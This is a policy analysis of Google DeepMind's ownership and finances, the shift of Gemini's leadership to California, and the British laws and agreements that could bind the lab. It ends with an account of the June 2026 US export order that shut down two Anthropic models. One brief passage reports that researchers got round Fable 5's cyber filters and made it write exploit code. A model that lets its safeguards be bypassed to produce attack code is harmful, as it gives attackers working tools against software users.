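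Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build a general-purpose AI. They registered the company on 23 September, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*. Few investors took the idea seriously, and much of the early money came from abroad. 虎嗅网's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese commentator's retelling of a Hassabis biography, reports that the American investor Peter Thiel took nearly half the shares for $2.3 million. It also reports that Elon Musk invested $5 million and that a representative of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing supplied $13.6 million of a $25 million round in 2013. This account is second-hand, but if it is roughly right, foreigners owned a large part of DeepMind before Google made an offer.

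Google confirmed its purchase of DeepMind on 26 January 2014. Press reports put the price between $400 million and $650 million. By the same Chinese account, Hassabis was tired of raising money and of proving the company's worth to investors. Google wanted to recruit him, and he wanted its computing power and the freedom to run the lab himself. Google also promised an ethics board to oversee the technology. It set one up, but neither company would name the members, so outsiders can't tell whether the board ever stopped anything.

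The founders were probably right about the money. DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but the lab made no profit until 2020, the year its AlphaFold system largely solved protein structure prediction. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* put the 2019 loss at $649 million, about 26 times the 2013 funding round. The first profit, £43.8 million, came entirely from sales to other Google companies. An independent DeepMind would have needed another very rich backer, and it isn't obvious that one existed in Britain.

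DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking a legal guarantee of their independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure used by non-profit organisations, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The talks ended that spring without an agreement. If the talks had succeeded, a board in London might have had the right to withhold a model from Google. But the board would still have depended on Google for chips and money, and might have been reluctant to use that right.

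In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its own AI research team in Mountain View, California. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined lab, which took responsibility for Gemini. This formally put someone in London in charge of Google's most important AI work. It also gave Google's management a much stronger reason to supervise the lab, because delays to Gemini, unlike delays to a paper on proteins, lose Google customers.

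Hassabis gained power for a while. *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he demanded and won more control after a fiasco with Google's image generation in 2024. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), a Reuters exclusive, cites an earlier Reuters investigation which found that he had worked against some projects that could have brought Alphabet revenue or a better position in the AI race. His allies at Google reject the idea that he neglected the business. Hassabis could therefore sometimes resist Google's California leadership from London, but his power to do so seems to have come from his job and his standing, and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, could change his job.

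### The August 2026 reorganisation

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) states that Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice president who reports to Pichai, and that the lab no longer has its own chief executive.

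The announcement mostly made official what had already happened. Kavukcuoglu, a Turkish computer scientist, joined DeepMind in 2012, before the sale. In 2025 Pichai also made him Google's chief AI architect, to put Gemini into all the company's products. Cai's sources said that Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year before the reorganisation, and that Hassabis had handed the management of Gemini to deputies soon after starting it in 2023.

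Kavukcuoglu works in Mountain View. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, dates his move there to 2026. 机器之心's *谷歌AI重组* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting, dates it to 2025 and places him beside Google co-founder Sergey Brin. By either account, he left London before he got the top job. Sebastian Borgeaud, who heads an important AI coding effort, also moved from Britain to California. Kavukcuoglu is the only Gemini co-lead still at the company, and Bloomberg found that many of the people leading the model's development now work in one place.

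Brin's part in this is informal but probably large. He has no executive title, but he and his co-founder, Larry Page, have together long held about half of Alphabet's votes. In April he told hundreds of staff at a town hall that the lab must move faster. One of Cai's sources said Brin has steered resources towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI without human help. In June he said publicly of Kavukcuoglu, "I poke and prod him and the team". Nobody based in London appears to have comparable influence over how Google trains its models.

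Google denies that power is moving. *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a spokesperson told Fortune the company remained committed to London, that Hassabis and much of the lab's leadership would stay there, and that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Three of the lab's engineers told Nolan that power was moving, and one called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". All three were anonymous, and staff who are upset about a reorganisation may exaggerate it. But Google's reply is about who stays in London and the lab's freedom to do research, so it could all be true even if people in California decide what goes into Gemini and when it is released.

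There are also two accounts of why Hassabis stepped back. Google's account is that he had been drifting away from management for a year and wanted to return to science. The other is that he lost a contest for control. The difference matters little for Britain, because the responsibility went to Mountain View either way. The Financial Times quoted a friend who said Hassabis was relieved and did not have to move to the United States. This suggests that running Gemini from London had come to look impractical.

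At a staff meeting the next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said that several non-technical teams would move out of the lab and into Google's corporate structure. Two people who knew about the meeting told Reuters this. It is a minor change by itself, but a lab with fewer lawyers, communications staff or policy people of its own has less capacity to take a position different from its parent's. (Reuters didn't list the teams, so these are guesses at the kind of work involved.)

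British ministers may not have fully adjusted to Hassabis handing over Gemini. When Andy Burnham telephoned the leaders of AI companies in November, after the handover, his contact at Google DeepMind was Hassabis. The call was still useful because Hassabis remains Alphabet's chief scientist, but a prime minister who wanted to delay a release would need to call Kavukcuoglu or Pichai.

### What the British company does

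The name DeepMind can refer to a division of Google or to a British company. The division, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London and research centres in the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Switzerland, and had roughly 6,000 staff in 2025. The founders registered the company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, in 2010. Kavukcuoglu runs the division, but neither he nor Hassabis is one of the company's two directors.

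The directors are Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, according to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, which they approved in July 2025. CorpSignals' *Deepmind Technologies Limited*, a commercial digest of company filings, lists one as resident in Ireland and the other in the United States. The company has a single share, with a nominal value of a hundredth of a penny. It is owned by a British holding company, and its ultimate parent is Alphabet.

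The company's accounts show that it took in £1,325 million in 2024, all of it from selling research to other Alphabet companies, and made a profit after tax of £174 million. It bills the rest of the group for its costs plus a margin, so the profit isn't a sign of commercial success. Its income exceeded its administrative costs by about 10% in 2023 and about 19% in 2024. Alphabet could presumably turn the profit into a loss by changing what it pays. Google's main American company, Google LLC, has promised in writing to support the British company financially for at least a year at a time.

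Other Alphabet companies directly employ DeepMind's whole workforce, according to *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act*, a statement by DeepMind's directors that Alphabet publishes on its website. Managers report on research collaborations and compliance to Alphabet's board, which shares the information with the relevant directors. DeepMind's accounts list the possible failure of other Alphabet companies to attract and keep talent as a risk to the business.

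The British company spends mainly on staff. Staff and related costs were £1,012 million in 2024, about nine-tenths of its administrative expenses, compared with £826 million out of £1,391 million in 2023. Its other administrative costs fell from roughly £564 million to £102 million, while staff costs rose by more than a fifth. The directors attribute the overall fall in expenses to lower charges from the rest of the group but don't say what those charges were for. Computing is an obvious candidate. If so, Alphabet stopped billing the British company for most of its chips soon after the merger.

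At the end of 2024 the company's physical assets were worth only £176,000, all of them furniture and fittings. It had written the value of its computer equipment down to zero.

#### How many people work in London

The accounts give no headcount because the company employs nobody directly. City AM reported that Google UK, Google's other British business, had 7,029 staff in 2024, down from 7,422. DeepMind's headcount can't be worked out from that figure, because some of those staff may work for DeepMind but surely most don't.

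The staff costs allow a very rough estimate of the British headcount. ITPro reported staff costs of £473 million for 2019 and a workforce of just over 1,000 in 2021, which suggests roughly £450,000 a head. At that rate, £1,012 million would pay for a little over 2,000 people, or about a third of the division. Pay for AI researchers has risen a lot since 2019, so the true number could be well below 2,000. The British office would still be one of the largest groups of frontier researchers outside the United States and China unless it were much smaller than this estimate.

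In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind moved into Platform 37, Google's new offices beside King's Cross station in London. In the same few months, Google finished moving Gemini's leadership to California. Google would be unlikely to move the lab into new London offices if it meant to leave Britain soon, so the most likely plan is for London to remain a large research site directed from elsewhere.

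### Chips, training and weights

Google DeepMind trains its models on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), chips that Google designs and doesn't have enough of. The lab has competed for them with Google's cloud division, which rents them to customers, and senior people in that division told Reuters they expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease the tension. Whoever at Google decides how to divide the chips has more power over the next Gemini than any researcher does.

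The British company's energy use shows that it did not run Gemini's training on equipment under its own control. The company consumed 7.4 million kilowatt-hours in 2024, including heating, which is an average of about 0.84 megawatts. A frontier training cluster draws tens or hundreds of megawatts. The total does not cover Google's data centres in Britain, whose electricity would appear in another company's figures.

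Google's 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models described a large fleet of Google-owned TPUs across several data centres but did not name the locations. Most of the training probably happens in the United States, an inference based on how much of Google's computing is there. The scale of Alphabet's spending also supports this inference. Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) gives Alphabet's expected spending on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026 as about $205 billion. The British company's turnover in 2024 was less than 1% of that.

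A provider needs a copy of a model's weights in every data centre that uses the model to answer requests. Gemini has so many users that there must be many copies, and some may well be in Britain. But a copy on a British server helps the British government only if someone in the country can access it and keep it running, and Google presumably controls the credentials and software from wherever it chooses. A more important question is whether staff in London could run Gemini if Google's headquarters in Mountain View told them not to. A company that guards its models against theft would have good reason to prevent that.

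Legal ownership of the weights is also unclear from the accounts. The only intangible asset on the British company's books is £1.2 million of goodwill, but accounting rules generally keep a company from listing its own research as an asset, so Gemini's weights might be missing even if the company owned them. The business model is better evidence that it doesn't own them. The company does contract research for the rest of Alphabet, and the customer usually keeps the results of such work.

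### The people who left

The argument that the UK is a frontier AI state because it hosts Google DeepMind relies heavily on know-how, so the departures of 2026 ought to matter. Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of Gemini, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic, as did his AlphaFold colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel. On the day of the reorganisation, Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, Gemini's two original technical leads, left to found Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le. Alphabet is an investor and will supply computing power.

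These departures affect Britain differently. Dean had spent 27 years at Google and came from the American side of the merger. Jumper, Adler and Pritzel all worked in London. If they still live there, Britain has lost almost nothing, and it may have gained a little because their knowledge is now spread over two developers. Simon Bouton, who oversaw the lab's operational staff, was reportedly leaving for CuspAI, which is also in London. David Silver had already left to start Ineffable Intelligence.

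By August the lab looked in trouble. Gemini 3 had briefly taken the lead in November 2025, but Anthropic and OpenAI soon overtook it. Its successor, Gemini 3.5 Pro, then missed three release dates. Engineers blamed a failure to prioritize coding, and some observers wondered whether Google was leaving the AI race.

Google recovered within about four months. It released four new versions of Gemini, named Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Business Standard, drawing on the Financial Times, reported on 30 November that the models had helped restore Google's standing and were competing at the top of industry benchmarks. Gemini 4 was publicly available by December.

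The people who left had probably done a good part of the work on Gemini 4, since Hassabis had already mentioned it by name in his farewell note of 5 August. Any effect of losing them would not show up until the models of 2027. But a recovery led from Mountain View suggests that Google can stay at the frontier without a chief executive in London.

Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that AI models increasingly help to develop their successors, and that this caused the recent leap in Gemini's abilities. If he is right and the trend continues, a frontier lab will depend less on its researchers and more on its chips and existing models. That would weaken Britain's position, because Britain has a fair share of Google DeepMind's researchers, but Google owns the chips and controls the best existing models.

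### If Alphabet left London

Suppose first that Alphabet moved the rest of the lab's leadership to California but kept the UK office. Much of Gemini's leadership has already moved, so the additional loss would be Hassabis, the long-term research programme and some senior scientists. The researchers who stayed would still pay British taxes and train British colleagues. Ministers would no longer be able to meet Hassabis at short notice, which might matter more than it sounds because much of the British government's relationship with the lab appears to depend on him.

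Closing the office would be far more serious. The British company would lose its only source of income. Its remaining assets would be some furniture and whatever the rest of Alphabet owed it, which was £459 million at the end of 2024. The Treasury would lose the company's corporation tax (a charge of £57 million in 2024) and probably much more in income tax on its payroll of about £1 billion. It is unclear whether the December 2025 agreement that gives British scientists priority access to the lab's tools would survive. Whether ministers could block any of this is a legal question.

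Britain would still have access to some of the lab's technology after the closure. Anyone who had downloaded Gemma, the lab's family of open-weight models, could keep using it, in Britain or elsewhere. AlphaFold's code and its database of more than 200 million protein structures are also public. Gemini would probably keep working for British customers, because they buy it from Google, which would still have a commercial reason to sell it.

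Britain would be left mainly with the people, and it is hard to guess how many would stay. Some would accept a transfer to California. Others have children at school or dislike the idea of living in America, and rival labs would try to recruit them from the day of the announcement. Britain might keep half of them or more. They could staff several good companies, but none would start with Google's chips, and researchers who had trained Gemini would probably owe Google a duty of confidence about how they did it.

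The same considerations make closure unlikely. Alphabet would lose hundreds of its best researchers to Anthropic and OpenAI to save a sum that is trivial beside its spending on data centres. A slow decline is more plausible. Google would make new senior appointments in Mountain View, and ambitious people in London would notice. Each move to California would be too small for a minister to object to. Engineers already describe a "background pressure" of things moving there.

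### What would settle it

A headcount by site and by task would help a great deal to show how far the lab is British in substance. Two thousand people in London who do a third of the work on Gemini's training would be a different asset from two thousand who mostly study biology, mathematics and weather. Google has these figures and could give them to a parliamentary committee without revealing anything about its methods.

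The contract between the British company and the rest of Alphabet would show who owns the models that people in London help to make. It might also show whether the British company may keep copies of its own work. If the company owned part of Gemini, the case for calling the lab British would be much stronger than it looks from the accounts.

Control is harder to document, because companies don't publish their internal arguments. The best evidence would be a case since August 2026 in which someone in London stopped or delayed a training run or release that Google's leadership in Mountain View wanted. One clear case would be stronger evidence than many statements of commitment to London. Records of who must approve a frontier training run, and who can copy or delete the finished weights, would be almost as good.

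Until someone produces such records, the British company's later accounts will be the most regular check. The 2026 accounts should be due by the end of September 2027. If staff costs have fallen well below 2024's £1,012 million, people have probably been leaving London, although Alphabet could cause the same fall by moving staff salaries to another company's books.

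## What British law and agreements could make Google DeepMind do

British ministers have powers over parts of Google DeepMind's business, under laws that Parliament wrote for takeovers, sensitive exports, monopolies and disasters. They have no general power over what the lab trains or releases. Outside a national emergency, none of these laws clearly lets a minister order a safety test before a model's release or stop a training run because of what the model might do.

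### The takeover law

The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* lets a minister "call in" a deal for review if the minister suspects that it may put national security at risk. The power depends on a trigger event, in which someone gains control of a company or an asset. For a company, this usually happens when someone's holding of shares or votes passes 25% or 50%, or reaches 75%. Gaining enough influence to affect the company's policy also counts.

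The Act does not cover Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014, because it applies only to events from 12 November 2020 onwards. Ministers probably couldn't have stopped the sale under the earlier regime, because DeepMind had almost no revenue. That regime covered only mergers and acquisitions of businesses, and generally required the target to have British turnover above £70 million, or the deal to create or enlarge a share of at least a quarter of some market. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, it led to 12 interventions in 17 years.

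Another law firm, Trowers & Hamlins, warns that the Act may apply to reorganisations within a single corporate group. If Alphabet later moved DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company, under a new holding company, a minister could probably call in the move even though Alphabet would still own both companies.

The rules on assets could matter more, because Britain would mostly want to keep code and weights. The Act covers "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value, and its examples include trade secrets, source code, algorithms and software. Model weights aren't on the list, but they fit the description well. The asset can even be abroad if someone uses it in connection with activities in Britain or to supply customers there, and Gemini is used in both ways.

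It is hard to identify when anyone gains control of Gemini. A person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right or interest that lets them use it, or direct its use, more than before. If the British company owned part of Gemini and assigned it to Google LLC, the main American company, the assignment would be a trigger event. But the contract-research arrangement suggests that Google LLC owns the results of the London research from the start. If so, an engineer who copies a file from London to California transfers nothing that Google LLC didn't already own. Whether the Act reaches Gemini at all may therefore depend on the contract between the two companies, which is not public.

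A minister must call in a completed event within six months of learning of it, and normally within five years of the event itself. The five-year limit doesn't protect a buyer who skipped a compulsory notification. The merger with Google Brain in April 2023 falls within five years, but it was public immediately, so the six months have surely run out. The government might still argue that ministers never learned of a particular transfer of rights within the merger. The reorganisation of August 2026 is recent enough, but it moved managers and responsibilities, and a minister could call it in only if rights or shares moved too.

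Where the Act applies, a minister can review a deal and then block it, unwind it or attach conditions, as far as these are necessary and proportionate to the risk. In 2022 the government made the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia sell most of its stake in a Welsh semiconductor factory, more than a year after it had taken full control. The same year the government stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company, which shows that the power covers know-how even when no business is sold. If Alphabet transferred a large block of rights out of the British company, ministers could in principle require a working copy to stay in Britain. They would have to show that the transfer to an American parent posed a risk to national security, which would be awkward for a British minister.

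### Exports, competition and emergencies

Export controls could give the government some leverage over Google DeepMind. The Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers require a licence before anyone sends listed technology out of the country, including electronically, even if the sender and recipient belong to the same corporate group. Engineers in London and Mountain View presumably work on shared code all day, so requiring a licence for that code could interrupt their collaboration within hours.

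But the technology has to be on a control list, or the exporter has to know or be told of a weapons-related or military use that the rules cover. The lists include items such as advanced chips and cryptography, but in 2025 they did not include the weights of general-purpose models. Ministers could add these by order, without a new Act, and the Export Control Act 2002 expressly allows controls that give effect to an international obligation. The Act also protects ordinary scientific communication from controls that go further than necessary, which DeepMind could cite to contest a control. British export controls apply to what leaves Britain, so they wouldn't cover a model that Google trained and kept in Iowa, or copies of London's code that are already in California.

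Competition law applies to Google more directly. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority can designate a company as having strategic market status, impose rules on its conduct and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The authority designated Google in general search in October 2025. The designation covered the AI-written answers in Google's search results but not the Gemini assistant, which the authority said it would keep under review. The authority could therefore make Google treat publishers more fairly when using their articles in those answers. It has to justify its rules by their benefits to competition and consumers, so it couldn't base one on a fear that the next Gemini might help someone build a weapon.

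In an emergency, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The government may make temporary regulations if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, if the need is urgent, and if existing law may not be enough. A disaster already under way would meet these conditions far more easily than a training run that might lead to one. The regulations can allow property to be confiscated or destroyed, so they could probably shut down a data centre in Slough. They lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament doesn't approve them. No government has used this part of the Act, even during the pandemic.

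Some peers wanted new emergency powers to shut down AI systems and data centres, which the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). The government rejected the idea on 11 September (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI*). The Cabinet Office said that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to a BBC report carried by Slashdot (*UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that a kill switch would do little to protect Britain from systems built in America.

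That argument is good for models made by people over whom Britain has no authority, but weaker for DeepMind's, since some of the people making Gemini live in London. The Cabinet Office doesn't seem to account for this difference in its statement.

### Where an AI law stands

Britain has no statute on frontier AI. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but no such bill had reached Parliament by early December 2026. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that in October the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that by December ministers wanted common international safeguards first and domestic legislation afterwards.

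A Commons committee had asked for more. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in British law. Four would matter most for DeepMind:

- nobody has a statutory right of access to a model before release
- developers don't have to report incidents
- controls on training and on a company's internal use of unreleased models are insufficient
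- the state lacks the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment

The committee also says that firms headquartered in the United States and China develop most of the best models, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". But British courts can reach DeepMind's London staff and its British company.

The closest thing to an AI law is a late amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which concerns essential services such as energy, water and health. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled the amendment on 19 October to help it find out how AI-related incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece for UnHerd, reads the amendment much more broadly. She says that if an energy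 company relies on an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier under the bill. The government could then inspect the developer, require tests and apply sanctions, wherever the developer was based.

In Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Debate*, a minister describes the bill more modestly, calling its scope "tight" and saying it focuses on services whose failure would threaten life. The minister was probably speaking before the AI amendment. Even if Smith is right, Google would come within the bill because a British power station uses Gemini, regardless of where DeepMind is based. Anthropic or OpenAI would be covered in the same way if a power station used their models.

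On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went beyond delaying a law and said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, because Britain might lose access to frontier models as a result. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) also cites a Guardian report that officials feared a new regulator could make the AI Security Institute lose its early access to American tools. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

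The available numbers only modestly support Reynolds. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. The EU has a comprehensive AI law and Britain has none. If that law caused the whole four-point difference, it affected about one release in 25. A British law might affect a larger share, since Britain is a smaller market and easier to skip. One missing model could also matter more than the percentage suggests if it were the best one.

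### The December 2025 memorandum

Without a statute, the government has relied on agreement. Its main agreement with the lab is DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, published on 11 December 2025. The parties are the technology secretary, acting for the Crown, and Google LLC of Mountain View. The British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, is not a party, although the title names Google DeepMind.

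Most of the promises run from Google to Britain, and their wording varies a good deal in firmness:

| Subject | What the memorandum provides |
|---|---|
| Science | British researchers "will receive priority access" to the lab's latest scientific models and tools |
| AI security | Google provides the AI Security Institute with priority technical access to its frontier models, and exchanges technical information |
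| Automated laboratories | The two sides will work together to support their launch in Britain |
| Schools | Google "will seek" to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum |
| Public services | The two sides will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer, and Google "may offer" engineering help |

The government commits to little beyond collaborating. It promises no money or contracts, and taking part will not affect Google's chances in any competition for public work.

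The scientific tools are AI co-scientist, which helps researchers form hypotheses; AlphaEvolve, which designs algorithms; AlphaGenome, for studying DNA; and WeatherNext, for weather forecasting. Early access to them is useful, but the memorandum doesn't specify whom British scientists have priority over, or for how long. It also doesn't entitle anyone to a copy of the weights, so Google could easily withdraw the tools.

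Google DeepMind promised a laboratory more firmly in its own announcement than in the memorandum. Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security* that the company would establish its first automated laboratory in Britain in 2026. Gemini and a team of researchers are to direct robots that make and test hundreds of materials a day, in the hope of finding better batteries, chips and superconductors. The memorandum gives no opening date, so Google could open the laboratory late, or not at all, without departing from the text it signed.

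The memorandum is also "voluntary, not legally binding" by its own terms, so no court would enforce it. It runs for 36 months, to about December 2028. Liz Kendall signed it for the Crown and Hassabis for Google LLC, so the break-up of her department and his change of post don't end it, but it now depends on their successors choosing to honour it.

Voluntary arrangements can still work. In October, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the AI Security Institute was testing the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon, and that the government had worked with the labs and the American government to retain access before release. Ministers needed that effort even though Google had promised priority access ten months earlier. However, the negotiations also covered other developers, and Google may have agreed readily.

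At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, Google promised to be open about how it tests its models for dangerous abilities. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking that promise, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing detailed safety information. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and there was little more the parliamentarians could do.

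### A training limit, worked through

Suppose Britain signs an international agreement to cap the size of training runs, the United States does not, and Google's next Gemini model would exceed the cap. The agreement would not bind DeepMind, because treaties don't change British law by themselves. Parliament would need to pass an Act forbidding anyone in Britain to carry out, direct or assist a run above the cap.

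London staff would then have to stop designing the run, writing code for it and monitoring it. The British company would have to stop selling research for the run to the rest of Alphabet, and any data centre in Britain could no longer be used for the training. Work on proteins, weather and smaller models could continue. A court could fine the company or, if the Act allowed it, imprison a manager who did not comply.

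In California, Kavukcuoglu's team would still have the code, the weights of the existing models, the chips and most of Gemini's leaders. No British order could make them forget what London had already taught them. They would lose the labour of their London colleagues, and the delay would depend on how much of it they had been using. A crude model gives an idea of the size:

new duration = old duration ÷ (1 − *s*)^*a*

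Here *s* is London's share of the work on frontier training. The exponent *a* runs from 0, if progress depends entirely on chips, to 1, if it depends entirely on researchers. London may have about a third of the division's staff. If it also does a third of the training work, a 12-month project takes 18 months when only researchers matter (*a* = 1) and a little under 15 months when chips matter equally (*a* = 0.5). If London does a tenth of the work, the delay with *a* = 0.5 is about three weeks.

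The lower end looks more likely, given where Gemini's leadership is now based. Google could also shorten the delay by having London staff take over permitted work from American staff, who could then join the training run. But the estimate leaves out the confusion of the first weeks, which could be serious if the order came halfway through a run and the only person who understood some component was in London. It also treats staff as interchangeable, which the best ones aren't. A delay of between a few weeks and a few months seems a fair guess. Google would still build the model, but the delay would hurt it in a close race.

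If instead the United States signed the agreement and Britain did not, an American order to Alphabet would stop training everywhere in the company, including London. British law would still allow the researchers in King's Cross to continue, but they would have no cluster to train on and their employer would be telling them to stop. A British minister who wanted the work to continue would have to find other chips and persuade researchers to resign. Britain's refusal might still matter to other developers, who could come to London to hire the researchers.

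The United States can stop Gemini, while Britain can only slow it down. Britain's signing an agreement to limit training runs would be more useful if the United States signed too, because British inspectors could question staff and demand documents in London. Engineers there would probably know if Google were planning a run above the limit, especially if they were working on it.

### Leverage, and the threat to leave

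A government can benefit from the power to slow a lab down without ever using it. A minister who could credibly threaten Google with another delay like that of Gemini 3.5 Pro could reasonably expect concessions, as long as they were less damaging to Google than the delay or moving the work elsewhere. Google might agree to give notice of large training runs, guarantee a period for testing, or keep a copy of certain scientific models in Britain, but it would not agree to abandon the next Gemini.

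The usual objection is that Alphabet would move the work to California, so Britain could use the power only once. Much of Gemini's leadership has already moved, though no British law was pushing it to leave, and existing law would do little to prevent the rest from following. Ministers might call in a transfer of the British company's assets under the 2021 Act, but researchers aren't assets and could still leave.

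Whether Alphabet would really move Google DeepMind abroad depends on what the law demands. For now it has a good reason to stay, because it fears losing researchers to Anthropic and OpenAI. A reporting duty wouldn't change this, since few companies would relocate hundreds of families to avoid one. A ban on large training runs would, because it would presumably apply to every developer in Britain, and rivals in London could no longer offer the same work. Researchers who wanted to do that work would have to emigrate anyway, and they could move with Alphabet.

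Parliament could avoid the problem by attaching its rules to sales, as Byrne suggests. Google would then have to meet them wherever it trained Gemini. British businesses spend more than £10 billion a year on Google's search advertising, so it has a lot to lose from a bad relationship with the country. But it could keep selling advertising in Britain while withholding the newest Gemini from British users, as Reynolds fears. Rules of this kind would give Britain some legal power over frontier models. Any country with enough customers can make them, though, so they would not strengthen the case that hosting DeepMind makes Britain a frontier state.

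Apple's response to a British order shows how an American company may react. In early 2025 the Home Office secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted data that users had stored online. Apple stayed in Britain but withdrew its strongest encryption option from British customers. The American government objected, and in August the American director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. According to reports that autumn, the Home Office tried again with an order limited to British users. Most people would find an order to break encryption more offensive than a safety test, so Google might get less public sympathy and American support than Apple did. Ministers still have reason to expect the American government to object.

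A single test case would clear up much of the legal uncertainty. If a minister called in a transfer of DeepMind's code or model rights within Alphabet and the company challenged the decision, a court might have to decide whether weights count as an asset under the 2021 Act and who held them before the transfer. Only a new statute could settle whether Britain can regulate training, but it could start modestly by requiring anyone who directs a very large training run from Britain to tell the government in advance. If Google complied and stayed, the threat of relocation would look exaggerated. By convention the government answers select committees within two months, so its reply to Byrne's committee is due in mid-January 2027.

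## How the United States cut off access to two models in June 2026

The American government's order of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, is its only publicly known use of export law to keep foreigners from using a finished AI model. Google was not directly involved, but the same kind of order could cover Gemini. What happened to Anthropic's foreign staff is the closest thing to evidence of how such an order would affect DeepMind's researchers in London.

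### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could buy Fable 5, which had filters to block requests that looked like preparation for a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations for defensive work, under its Project Glasswing programme. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company who said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

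Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way round the filters. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The two sides disagree about how much this mattered. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that the trick made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result, but its account is more specific than anything the government published.

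The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived on Friday at 5:21pm in Washington, or 10:21pm in London. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes its central demand, that Anthropic get a licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply.

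American export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States, along with any organisation incorporated elsewhere. An AI company can usually tell from an internet address which country a customer is in, but not whether a customer in Boston is a Canadian on a student visa, or which of the people sharing a company account in Chicago are French. Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Blocking only foreign addresses would have left thousands of possible violations, so Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

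Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick partly relented. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that he had cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions. The second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also exempted the foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic itself. A British engineer at an approved American company could therefore use Mythos 5 from that day, but one at a British bank could not. Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved institutions "at any time".

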